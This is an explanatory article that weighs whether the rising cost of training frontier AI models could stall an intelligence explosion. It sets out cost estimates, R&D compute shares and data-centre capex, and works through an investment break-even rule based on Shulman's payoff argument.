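# Could the cost of training frontier AI models stall an intelligence explosion?

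## How could the cost of training stop an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that capabilities grow faster and faster. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s. It has become a practical question because AI companies want to automate all of their research, and AI systems already write most of their code, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Each generation of models has cost several times more to train than the one before. If AI can take over AI research only after several more such generations, an explosion depends on somebody paying for them, and on enough chips and electricity to train them.

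The *cost argument* is the claim that training costs will outgrow the available money or compute before an intelligence explosion can begin or finish. The *payoff argument* is the reply that the expected revenue from automating labour is large enough to justify the spending.

### What the money buys

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Training one takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Developers feed text, images and other data through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. *Compute* means either this arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or the stock of chips that can do it. Because chips differ in capacity, analysts often measure a stock in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 processor.

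The final training run produces the released model. Its main stage occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Before that run, researchers try out ideas in experiments, often on smaller models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final runs and the rest to experiments.

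Running a trained model is called inference. R&D compute includes experiments, final training runs, and the inference that a developer's own staff use for research, such as writing code or testing ideas. It excludes only inference for customers, which brings in revenue.

Estimates of training cost are often *amortised*, meaning that they count only the share of the chips' purchase price that the training run uses up, plus energy. For example, if a builder buys a van for $30,000, expects it to last five years and uses it for a two-month job, the job uses up one thirtieth of the van's life. Its amortised cost is $1,000 plus fuel, but the builder still had to find $30,000 at the start. For an AI company, the upfront spending on chips, buildings and power equipment is called capital expenditure, or capex. A company might be able to afford the amortised cost of a run but fail to raise the capex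 for the data centre.

Developers keep buying compute because using more of it has reliably produced better models. Scaling laws are observed patterns that relate a model's performance to its size and the resources used to train it. When developers multiply training compute by ten, performance tends to improve by a predictable amount. Bengio and colleagues note that this pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, though it could fail at larger scales. Each improvement is also more expensive than the last. If each equal step takes ten times the compute of the one before, three steps take a thousand times the original amount.

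Scaling laws mostly concern technical measures of error, but Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) ran a smaller test of practical ability in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They took two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. They compared each model's training compute with its *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a human would need) that the model completes half the time. On logarithmic axes, the points lay close to straight lines of similar slope over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The lines flattened somewhat at the top. This may be partly because the largest Llama models had too little training data for their size, since correcting for that improved the fit. The researchers do not regard results from two families as decisive.

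AI progress depends on how efficiently developers use compute as well as how much they have. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so doubling it halves the compute required. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) split the growth of the past decade into three factors. Compute per dollar rose about 1.5-fold a year, investment in computing hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Together, they increased "effective compute" roughly tenfold a year. Rising training costs could most directly limit the growth in investment.

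### From Good's machine to self-sustaining acceleration

Cost has been part of the idea of an intelligence explosion from the start. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) supposed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only a few per cent more than that. Once people had educated this last machine and explained how it was built, it could help design a larger but "far more economical" successor. Good guessed that this would happen by 1978. He expected the first such machine to be expensive, because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons, but judged that it "would be cheap at the price". He assumed that there was only one expensive threshold and that costs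 would fall once a machine had crossed it. Sceptics who point to cost now question both assumptions.

The term "intelligence explosion" came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* reproduces the central passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

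Later writers have been less sure that "unquestionably" is justified. Eliezer Yudkowsky treated the issue as a question of growth rates, asking how much a mind gains by reinvesting its cognitive work in improving itself. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues, who are mostly economists, use the term only for capabilities going to infinity in finite time. The looser definition is more useful for questions of cost, because a budget would run out long before capabilities came near infinity.

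Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish two ideas that Good treated as one. AI research becomes *automatable* when AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at an equal cost. A system that matched a human researcher but cost ten times as much to run would not qualify. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI progress speeds up even when outside inputs, such as human researchers and compute, stop growing.

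AI could do all of a company's research, and design its own successors as Good's machine would, without setting off an intelligence explosion. Each discovery makes the AI researchers a little better but also uses up one of the easier ideas. If ideas get harder to find faster than the researchers improve, progress continues but slows down. Economists describe these two effects with elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another.

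### The two arguments, premise by premise

The cost argument runs as follows.

1. More capable models need more compute.
2. Compute costs money, and budgets have had to grow because chips have not become cheaper fast enough. By the estimate that *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites from the research group Epoch AI, the amortised cost of a frontier model's final run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016.
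3. Budgets and chip supply are finite, so growth at such rates must end.
4. The capability that AI needs in order to do AI research may lie beyond the largest effort that anyone can pay for or supply.

If all four premises hold, and what the fourth says may happen does happen, spending levels off while humans are still doing the research, and no intelligence explosion begins. Few people would dispute that budgets are finite. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which is also the hardest to check because nobody knows how much compute it takes to reach the threshold. The first premise holds only for a given set of algorithms, and better algorithms bring the threshold closer.

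In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, Bengio and colleagues write that "ever-larger investments will be required to sustain the same rate of capability improvements". They estimate that computing for a frontier training run costs about $500 million, and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. They add that many businesses were struggling to adopt AI, which made investments of hundreds of billions of dollars "a bet on uncertain returns". If the revenue failed to appear, companies might cut back sharply. Training compute, which had been growing about fivefold a year, would then grow much more slowly, and further gains would have to come mainly from better algorithms. The report also presents four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stalled progress to acceleration, and treats all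 of them as plausible by 2030.

The payoff argument has premises of its own.

1. AI that could do much of the work people are paid for would create enormous economic value.
2. Its sellers would collect enough of that value as revenue. Their share is called *value capture*.
3. Investors who expect this revenue will pay for training before it arrives, and sales of each generation will help to fund the next.
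4. The money will buy enough chips and power, soon enough, to reach the capability in question.

On these premises, even a trillion dollars of spending could be a sound investment, and a rising training bill would be no reason to expect a stall. The dispute is over the limit on budgets, not over whether capability takes compute or whether compute is expensive.

The feedback in the third premise already exists. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models raise a firm's revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and the chips make better models. They add that outside investment, rather than current revenue, pays for most of what AI developers spend. The premise therefore depends heavily on investors' expectations, which is one reason investors watch a developer's *run rate*, its recent revenue scaled up to a year. For a fast-growing company, the run rate can be far above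 its revenue over the past twelve months.

The second premise also doesn't follow from the first, because a better model may not be worth its price. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains fitted the scaling laws, and Bengio and colleagues take this as a sign that more scaling may not always bring proportionate economic value. As for the fourth premise, the promise of revenue may persuade a bank to lend, but it doesn't speed up the construction of power stations.

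### Ways to stall, before and after the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and broader economic growth as possible constraints on future compute. Each could stall an intelligence explosion in a different way, with different warning signs.

Investors might stop paying for training if revenue fell short of expectations or they lost confidence in future revenue. This could happen quickly, even with chips still available to buy. It could also reverse quickly, since the obstacle would be a belief about returns. The safety report warns of this kind of halt.

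An intelligence explosion might also stall because suppliers can't keep up with demand, even if investors are willing to pay. New chip factories, data centres and power plants take years to build. In the meantime, extra money mostly raises the price of existing equipment, so spending can keep rising while the growth of compute slows, and the stall would not show up in spending figures alone.

The last possibility is that the economy is too small to sustain the growth in spending. Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year grows almost a hundredfold in five years, while the world economy normally grows by a few per cent a year. Even with confident investors and capable suppliers, spending would eventually have to slow to the economy's growth rate, unless AI sped up economic growth before spending reached that limit.

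None of these stalls would halt AI progress, because developers would still have their existing compute. If the world's stock of chips stopped growing tomorrow, developers could go on training new models with better algorithms and data, since each training run frees its chips after some months. They could also let a run go on for longer. They would have to pay to replace chips that wear out, but the new chips would do more computation per dollar. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would cut the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. *Sovereign by necessity?* gives a comparable example for training, in which a developer in 2026 could spend single-digit millions of dollars to replicate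 a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023.

However, those rates come from years when research budgets were growing fast, and they might fall if that growth stalled. Whitfill and colleagues model this dependence as dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. A positive β means that each further percentage gain is harder to find. If E stays constant, A still rises every year, but by a shrinking percentage. If compute keeps growing at half its former rate, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves in the long run.

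Whitfill and colleagues then ran the model with OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows after about 2028. It projected that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued unbroken. Both dates depend on the trend from 2019 to 2025 and would change with a different one, but in either case the stall would be a delay of some years.

Their model assumes that experimental compute is the bottleneck in research, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. That assumption is easier to defend if the stall comes before AI can do AI research. Human researchers would then keep improving algorithms, but more slowly, using roughly the chips they already had. Even if budgets didn't grow, AI would get closer each year to being able to do AI research, and it might still reach that point later.

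If a stall came after that point, developers could still use their chips to run AI systems as researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at AI research, at running costs like those of today's systems, a single leading developer would have enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ today. A workforce of that size might keep improving algorithms on a fixed stock of hardware, and each improvement would let the same hardware run more researchers or better ones. But it might also spend its time waiting for chips to test its ideas. The limited data that Chan and colleagues review suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but the researchers could not establish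 whether experiments must grow that way.

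## What does a frontier model cost to train, and how fast is the cost rising?

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on a model, so most figures for training cost are outside estimates. The growth rate of 2.4-fold a year mentioned above comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues from Epoch AI and Stanford University. The researchers searched a database of notable AI models and found 45, released between October 2015 and December 2023, that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. They then estimated the cost of each model's final training run.

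### From the price of a chip to the cost of a run

Their preferred method starts with the price of the hardware. Frontier developers mostly train on graphics processing units (GPUs), a market Nvidia dominates, or on Google's own chips, called TPUs. Cottier and colleagues looked up what each GPU sold for and added the cost of the rest of the server, which raises the total by about 64% on average. Linking thousands of servers into one cluster adds another 23%. A $10,000 chip therefore costs about $20,000 once it is installed in a cluster. Google has never sold its TPUs, so the researchers had to guess their cost. They used a midpoint between an estimate of what a TPU costs to make and the price of a comparable GPU, which came to about $5,000 a chip.

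The next step is to work out how much of the hardware's value the run uses up. The van in the earlier example wore out with use. Chips lose value mostly because newer chips do more computation per dollar. Cottier and colleagues assume that this takes 0.14 orders of magnitude off the value each year, which leaves 72% of the purchase price after one year and 52% after two. The amortised hardware cost of a run is then approximately

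value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss (0.14 × ln 10). Suppose a developer pays $300 million for 10,000 chips with their servers and network, and starts a 90-day run a year later. By then the hardware is worth about $217 million. It loses about 8% of that over the 90 days, so the amortised cost is about $17 million.

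The researchers then add the cost of energy, which is the chip-hours multiplied by the power each chip draws, an allowance for cooling and power distribution, and the price of electricity. On average, energy made up only 9% of the cost of a run. The chips made up 44%, the rest of the servers 29% and the network 17%.

For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, this method gives $40 million, while buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. The estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra is only $30 million, even though it took more compute than GPT-4. Google doesn't pay Nvidia's markup on its own chips (TPUs), and by the researchers' depreciation rule those chips had already lost more than half their value when training began. A good part of the difference in estimated cost between two models can therefore come from accounting. Cottier and colleagues consider their estimates for single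 models accurate only to within a factor of three or four for GPUs and a factor of five for TPUs. The estimates also exclude the cost of the building and of acquiring the training data.

As a check, they priced the same runs at cloud rental rates by multiplying chip-hours by the price of a chip-hour. The results were about twice as high on average. They think rental prices overstate the true cost, because the largest developers own their chips or negotiate private rates.

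For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), they also tried to estimate the full cost of development, including experiments, failed attempts and staff. They estimated staff costs from the number of contributors each developer named, a rough guess at how much time each person gave, and pay of about $330,000 a year. Staff pay, including shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total. The amortised hardware cost of developing GPT-4 was $90 million, more than double the figure for the final run alone.

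### Two growth rates

Across the 45 models, the cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. At that rate, the cost doubles about every nine months. Estimating costs from rental prices gave a similar rate of 2.6, and excluding models trained on TPUs, whose costs are the least certain, raised the growth rate to 2.9. Cottier and colleagues' revised paper, which covers 41 models, gives the same central rate, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

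Cottier, Rahman and colleagues thought that eight years of exponential growth made a stall in the next few years unlikely. But in a summary of their work, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), they named investment as a key potential bottleneck, because developers would struggle to raise enough capital unless investors believed in the returns.

That estimate is out of date, because its data stop at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, after inflation.

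The three rates are roughly consistent. The cost of a run is roughly the compute it needs divided by the compute that a dollar buys, so the cost should grow about 5 ÷ 1.49, or 3.4-fold, a year. The match is loose because the figures cover different periods and chip prices don't fall smoothly. Epoch AI notes that performance per dollar hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Costs have risen despite better chips because developers have multiplied the compute in a run by five each year, while better chips have cut the price of a given amount of compute by only about a third a year.

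The increase from 2.4 to 3.5 doesn't necessarily mean that costs have begun to rise faster, because the two figures come from different samples. The older sample goes back to 2016 and includes systems such as the Go-playing AlphaGo Zero, while the dashboard follows language models from 2020, the period in which developers were scaling them up fastest. The compute in each run must have grown faster in the newer sample, because chips can't explain the increase. Cottier and colleagues assumed that performance per dollar improved by about 38% a year, and the newer figure is 49%, which by itself would slow the growth of costs.

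The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the cost of a frontier run at $500 million in February 2026. If GPT-4 cost $40 million in March 2023, growth of 2.4-fold a year would have raised the cost of a frontier run to about $500 million by then, and growth of 3.5-fold a year would have raised it to about $1.5 billion. The report's figure favours the slower rate, but only weakly, because the two projections differ by a factor of three and the GPT-4 estimate alone could be wrong by that much.

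The data needed to settle the question are scarce. Since 2024, few developers of closed models, whose weights the company does not release, have disclosed enough for outsiders to estimate training compute with any precision. Closed-model developers are mostly the companies with the most expensive training runs. The most recent part of any cost trend is therefore based on a few models and a good deal of inference about the rest.

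### How far away is a trillion-dollar run?

A trillion dollars is 2,000 times the $500 million in the safety report. If the cost of a run grew 3.5-fold a year from that starting point, it would reach $1 trillion in about six years, in early 2032. At 2.4-fold a year, it would take nearly nine years, until late 2034.

| Years after early 2026 | Cost of one run at 3.5× a year | Cost of one run at 2.4× a year |
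|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2 | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| 4 | $75 billion | $17 billion |
| 6 | $920 billion | $96 billion |
| 8 | $11 trillion | $550 billion |

The date of the trillion-dollar run depends far more on the growth rate than on the starting cost. Starting from $1 billion instead of $500 million would bring the run forward by less than ten months at either rate, while switching between the two rates would move it by more than two and a half years.

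These figures aren't a forecast, because the calculation assumes that someone will decide every year to multiply the budget again, and it leaves out revenue, lenders, and limits on chips and power. Buying the hardware would also take far more money than the last rows of the table show. GPT-4's hardware cost twenty times as much as the training run. At the same ratio, a run with an amortised cost of $1 trillion would need $20 trillion of equipment. A developer could manage with less equipment by training for longer on the same chips, and training times have been growing by about 20% a year, according to a figure that Cottier and colleagues cite. But training times can't keep growing forever, because the developer needs a model to sell.

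The extrapolation does support the cost argument's premise that such growth must end. At either rate, it has to slow by some time in the 2030s.

### The research around the final run

A final run of $500 million is also only a small part of the cost of producing the model. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final runs. Of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute that year, about $500 million paid for the final runs of the models it released, including GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other R&D.

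One company in one year might be an exception. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) could check two more because the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Both had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final runs separately. They divided the FLOP each run needed by the FLOP a chip delivers in an hour under realistic conditions, then multiplied the result by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later, since companies pay for the research some months before a model comes out.

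| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The exact percentages are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run total comes from one model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models' final runs lowers the company's share to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai reported only what it paid to outside compute providers, so its true R&D spending may be higher and its share lower. Final runs also probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often, between jobs or after a failure. Still, Denain and Wu found the same broad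 pattern at companies whose budgets differ by a factor of more than twenty.

These figures make older estimates of development cost look low. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the total compute for developing a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run. The newer shares imply a multiple of roughly 4 to 10, although they cover everything a company worked on in a year, including ideas for later models.

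If R&D compute costs ten times as much as the final runs and grows at the same 3.5-fold yearly rate, a developer's yearly research bill reaches $1 trillion in a little over four years, compared with six years for the cost of a final run. A developer whose budget stopped growing could still make its final run bigger by taking chips away from experiments. But training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so even a tenfold increase would keep the trend going for less than a year and a half, and it would leave little compute for the research that makes algorithms more efficient.

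### What a $5.5 million model costs

The best-known case of a developer reporting a strong model at a tiny fraction of the usual price is DeepSeek V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its reported training cost of about $5.5 million covers only the final run, according to *LLM History Series*, a set of lecture slides. The figure leaves out the staff, the earlier runs and the infrastructure the company had built up over years.

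The fair comparison for DeepSeek V3 is therefore with the $40 million for GPT-4's final run, not with the billions that American companies spend on data centres. V3's final run cost about a seventh as much, less than two years later. That saving is no more than one would expect from the annual improvements in hardware and algorithms that Genewein and colleagues report. If final runs took up the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies above, the total compute cost of developing V3 would be between $25 million and $57 million, excluding staff pay.

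A cheap model also can't show that the frontier has become cheap, because its developer may have learned from the leader. As Denain and Wu argue, when most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can repeat the result for much less. It may pick up ideas from publications and rumours, or train on a leading model's output, as Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing on a large scale with its Claude models. If this is right, followers should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. That fits MiniMax but not Z.ai, and three companies are too few to tell. The company at the front, however, has nobody to copy. An intelligence explosion needs capabilities that no model yet has, so the leader's costs are the relevant ones, at least until somebody has reached those capabilities.

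### What the two leading laboratories pay for compute

A company's total compute spending, which covers R&D and inference for customers, has been growing about as fast as the cost of a single training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports, in an entry dated 18 November 2026, that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

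The Anthropic figure is more reliable than most numbers in this field because the company had to disclose its finances to sell shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives a compute bill of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, the amended filing shows that the bill for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%. That implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion, including about $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

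About $2.38 billion of the first-half bill went on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or about two thirds, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier, that share was about half. Figures that Epoch AI compiled for 2025 imply that R&D took an even larger share of compute spending at smaller developers, about 80% at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai.

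If Anthropic spent a tenth of that $5.93 billion on final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, those runs cost about $600 million in six months, spread over however many models it trained. Nobody outside the company knows whether the share is still a tenth. But $600 million is of the same order as the safety report's $500 million for one run, which suggests that a company could have a bill of $40 billion a year while each final run still cost hundreds of millions or a few billion dollars.

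The split of compute between research and customers isn't fixed either. Anthropic told investors that it shares one pool of compute across all its workloads, and that customers want more than it can supply. A chip that trains a model this month can serve paying customers the next. This makes a large compute bill easier to afford than the cost of research alone would suggest, but research must also compete with those customers for chips.

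### What a trillion dollars of data centres would buy

Before a model can be trained, someone has to build the data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. A gigawatt is enough to power roughly a million American homes, and the largest AI data centres are only now approaching that size. At that up-front cost, $1 trillion would pay for about 26 gigawatts.

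The estimate is for a hypothetical US facility that runs on grid power and contains only one type of Nvidia server. Actual costs vary with the location, servers and power source. In another estimate, Epoch AI puts the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that rate, a trillion dollars would buy about 23 gigawatts.

Estimating the cost of a run from the price of a data centre requires spreading that price over the life of the equipment. Epoch AI does this in the model behind the one-gigawatt estimate, and arrives at about $8.5 billion a year, including energy, maintenance and a return on the capital. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the servers are worth keeping for only three years, and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven.

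If a developer owned all 26 gigawatts and used them for a single three-month run, the run would cost about $56 billion, at $8.5 billion per gigawatt a year. From $500 million, the cost of a run reaches $56 billion in a little under four years at 3.5-fold annual growth and in about five and a half at 2.4-fold, which means between late 2029 and the middle of 2031. A run that needs $1 trillion of data centres is therefore much closer than a run that itself costs $1 trillion, which is six to nine years away on the trends above.

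If the money runs out, it will probably run out at this point, because the developer or its partners must raise the trillion dollars before the run begins. Industry-wide AI capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. But that money pays for many companies' chips, and most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. For a run on this scale, one developer would need about as much money as the whole industry now invests in a year.

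## Why might a trillion dollars of spending be worth it?

Employers worldwide pay tens of trillions of dollars a year for human work, and a company whose AI could do much of that work might collect a share of the money. Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this argument in a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked him whether AI would be able to speed up AI research before the money for training ran out.

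Shulman replied that the world economy was worth about $100 trillion a year, of which $50 trillion to $70 trillion went to wages. AI that could do all human work would take over that labour and then increase output. He concluded that the finished project would justify spending on the scale of the whole world economy, as long as it didn't end in catastrophe.

### From a billion dollars to a trillion

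Investors can commit a trillion dollars in stages. Shulman proposed judging each stage separately, by its risk and the extra revenue it could bring. In 2023 he was sure that companies would spend $1 billion on a model. There was talk at Google and Microsoft that one percentage point of the search market was worth about that much, and large technology companies already had R&D budgets of tens of billions. A $100 billion model would take several years of those budgets. He expected companies to go that far if each larger model kept opening up new uses, such as self-driving cars or routine software engineering.

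A trillion-dollar run would also need new chip factories. Shulman thought that high enough earnings would speed up their construction. If an AI system running on one chip could do work for which employers pay a skilled professional $100 an hour, it would earn $16,800 a week by working around the clock. A $40,000 chip would then pay for itself in less than three weeks. Shulman thought a system as good as the best software engineers could earn close to $10 million a year per chip. Buyers earning that much could pay many times the current price for chips, and manufacturers could then afford to build factories much faster.

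This calculation assumes that one chip can replace one professional, and that the work still sells for $100 an hour once millions of chips can do it. If competition cut the price to $1 an hour, the chip would earn $8,760 a year and take more than four and a half years to pay for itself, even with free electricity. Denain and Wu used rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Much of the payoff argument depends on where the price of AI labour ends up between those rental prices and a professional's wage.

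Shulman also described how the sequence could break down. Partial automation sometimes earns very little. A self-driving system that has ten times as many accidents as a human saves the driver's wage but costs more than that to insure. If most jobs are like this, most of the revenue will come only when AI can do whole jobs reliably, and the models before that point won't earn enough to pay for their successors. Shulman could imagine companies spending $100 billion on a model and then finding that progress in software had slowed. By then they would have used up a one-time opportunity to move money, chips and researchers into AI from elsewhere, and budgets could then grow only about as fast as the economy. He thought it more likely that spending on that scale would be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

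Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicts that AI revenue will grow rapidly and that many trillions of dollars will soon go into chips, data centres and power. According to Axios' summary of the essay, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he expected big technology companies to invest many hundreds of billions each, and thought one of them would probably sell bonds worth hundreds of billions. The payoff he describes is also larger than the wage bill. He argues that hundreds of millions of AI systems could do a decade's worth of algorithmic research in a year or less, which would take AI from human level to far beyond it.

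Spending has since moved in the direction he predicted. Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the biggest technology companies will spend $700 billion on AI in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, and several estimates of more than $1 trillion in 2027. It also warns that the spending may never pay off. Budgets of this size are good evidence that companies find the payoff argument convincing or fear their rivals, but they don't show that the argument is right.

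Investors were less convinced than Shulman, as he admitted in the second part of his Dwarkesh Podcast interview. If AI were going to grow to the scale of the world economy within ten years, he said, AI companies should already make up a large fraction of the world's investments. Their shares had beaten the market, but by far less than this would require. He thought investors were slow to catch on, as the technology industry and universities had been when they neglected neural networks for years. A sceptic could reply that the share prices reflected the considered judgement of people with money at stake.

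### A rule for the investment

The argument becomes easier to test as a rule. A developer that cares only about profit should spend the money if

probability of success × yearly wage bill × share automated × value capture × margin × years of use > cost

after discounting future profits. The share automated is the fraction of paid work that the new system takes over, and value capture is the seller's share of that work's value. The margin is the part of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. It should leave out the price of any chips that the original outlay has already paid for.

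If the wage bill is $60 trillion, the middle of Shulman's range, a successful system that automates 10% of it would do $6 trillion of work a year. If the developer captures 10% of that value, it would receive $600 billion a year, and a 60% margin would leave a profit of $360 billion. Over five years the profit totals $1.8 trillion, so spending $1 trillion breaks even if the chance of success is at least 56%.

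Discounting raises the chance of success the project needs to be worth the spending. If the developer's investors want a return of 10% a year, and each year's profit arrives at the end of the year, the five years of profit are worth $1.36 trillion at the start, and the project needs a 73% chance of success. If customers take two years longer to adopt the system, it needs 89%. At a required return of 20% and with no delay, it needs 93%. Shulman said that investors who believed in an intelligence explosion would demand extremely high interest rates, because they could expect to double their money quickly elsewhere. Widespread belief in the payoff would therefore make money more expensive to borrow, though easier to find.

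The next table changes one input at a time and leaves out discounting. The wage bill varies over Shulman's range, and the other ranges are illustrative.

| Input | Worked case | Chance of success needed at a low value | Chance of success needed at a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage bill | $60 trillion | 67% (at $50 trillion) | 48% (at $70 trillion) |
| Share automated | 10% | Loses money even if it succeeds (at 2%) | 11% (at 50%) |
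| Value capture | 10% | Loses money even if it succeeds (at 2%) | 11% (at 50%) |
| Margin | 60% | 83% (at 40%) | 42% (at 80%) |
| Years of use | 5 | Loses money even if it succeeds (at 2 years) | 28% (at 10 years) |

The rule multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the profit. The decision therefore depends most on the inputs that people know least about. The wage bill hardly affects it, since nobody doubts its rough size. The share automated and value capture could each be several times higher or lower than in the worked case, and either alone could determine whether the spending is worth it. The years of use are the next most important input.

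A single figure for the share of work automated also leaves out much of what attracts investors, which is the chance of a far larger payoff. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance of automating half of all work and expects to earn nothing otherwise. With the other inputs unchanged, success would bring in $9 trillion, so the expected profit is $900 billion, almost enough to cover the outlay. People who take full automation seriously can therefore think the investment sensible even if they expect it to fail, but those who give full automation no chance have to justify the whole trillion with more ordinary products.

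In a real decision, the rule should count only the work that the new system adds. If existing models could already automate 4% of the wage bill, the new one would add only six of the ten percentage points, and the break-even chance of success would rise from 56% to 93%. The rule should also count the value of the data centres left over if the project fails. If the owner could recover half their cost by selling or reusing them, the break-even chance would fall from 56% to 38%.

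Spending in steps helps too. At a 30% chance of success, the worked case returns an average of $540 billion on a trillion dollars, which is a bad investment. But suppose a $100 billion model would reliably show whether the trillion-dollar one would work. The developer would pay for the smaller model, go ahead 30% of the time, and make a profit of $800 billion on the larger model each time it did. The average gain is $240 billion, or $140 billion after paying for the trial. Real trials are less reliable, but the example shows why Shulman's step-by-step approach can support a project that would make no sense as a single bet.

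### How much work, and how soon?

Some economists expect AI to do far less than the worked case assumes. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.5% over the following decade, while economists at Goldman Sachs estimated nearly 10%. *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (Martens, 2024), a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, compares the two estimates. Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect a smaller share of human tasks and save less on each than Goldman Sachs did, and he expected fewer new tasks and less extra investment in the economy.

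Whether a trillion dollars of spending is worth it depends on which of these estimates is right. Martens puts the yearly output of the advanced economies at $75 trillion, so a 0.5% gain is worth $375 billion a year. If the sellers capture 10% of that value at a 60% margin, they make about $110 billion in profit over five years of use, and a trillion-dollar outlay would lose money even if success were certain. On the same assumptions, a 10% gain is worth $7.5 trillion a year and brings the sellers $2.25 trillion in profit, which would justify the outlay if the chance of success were at least 44%.

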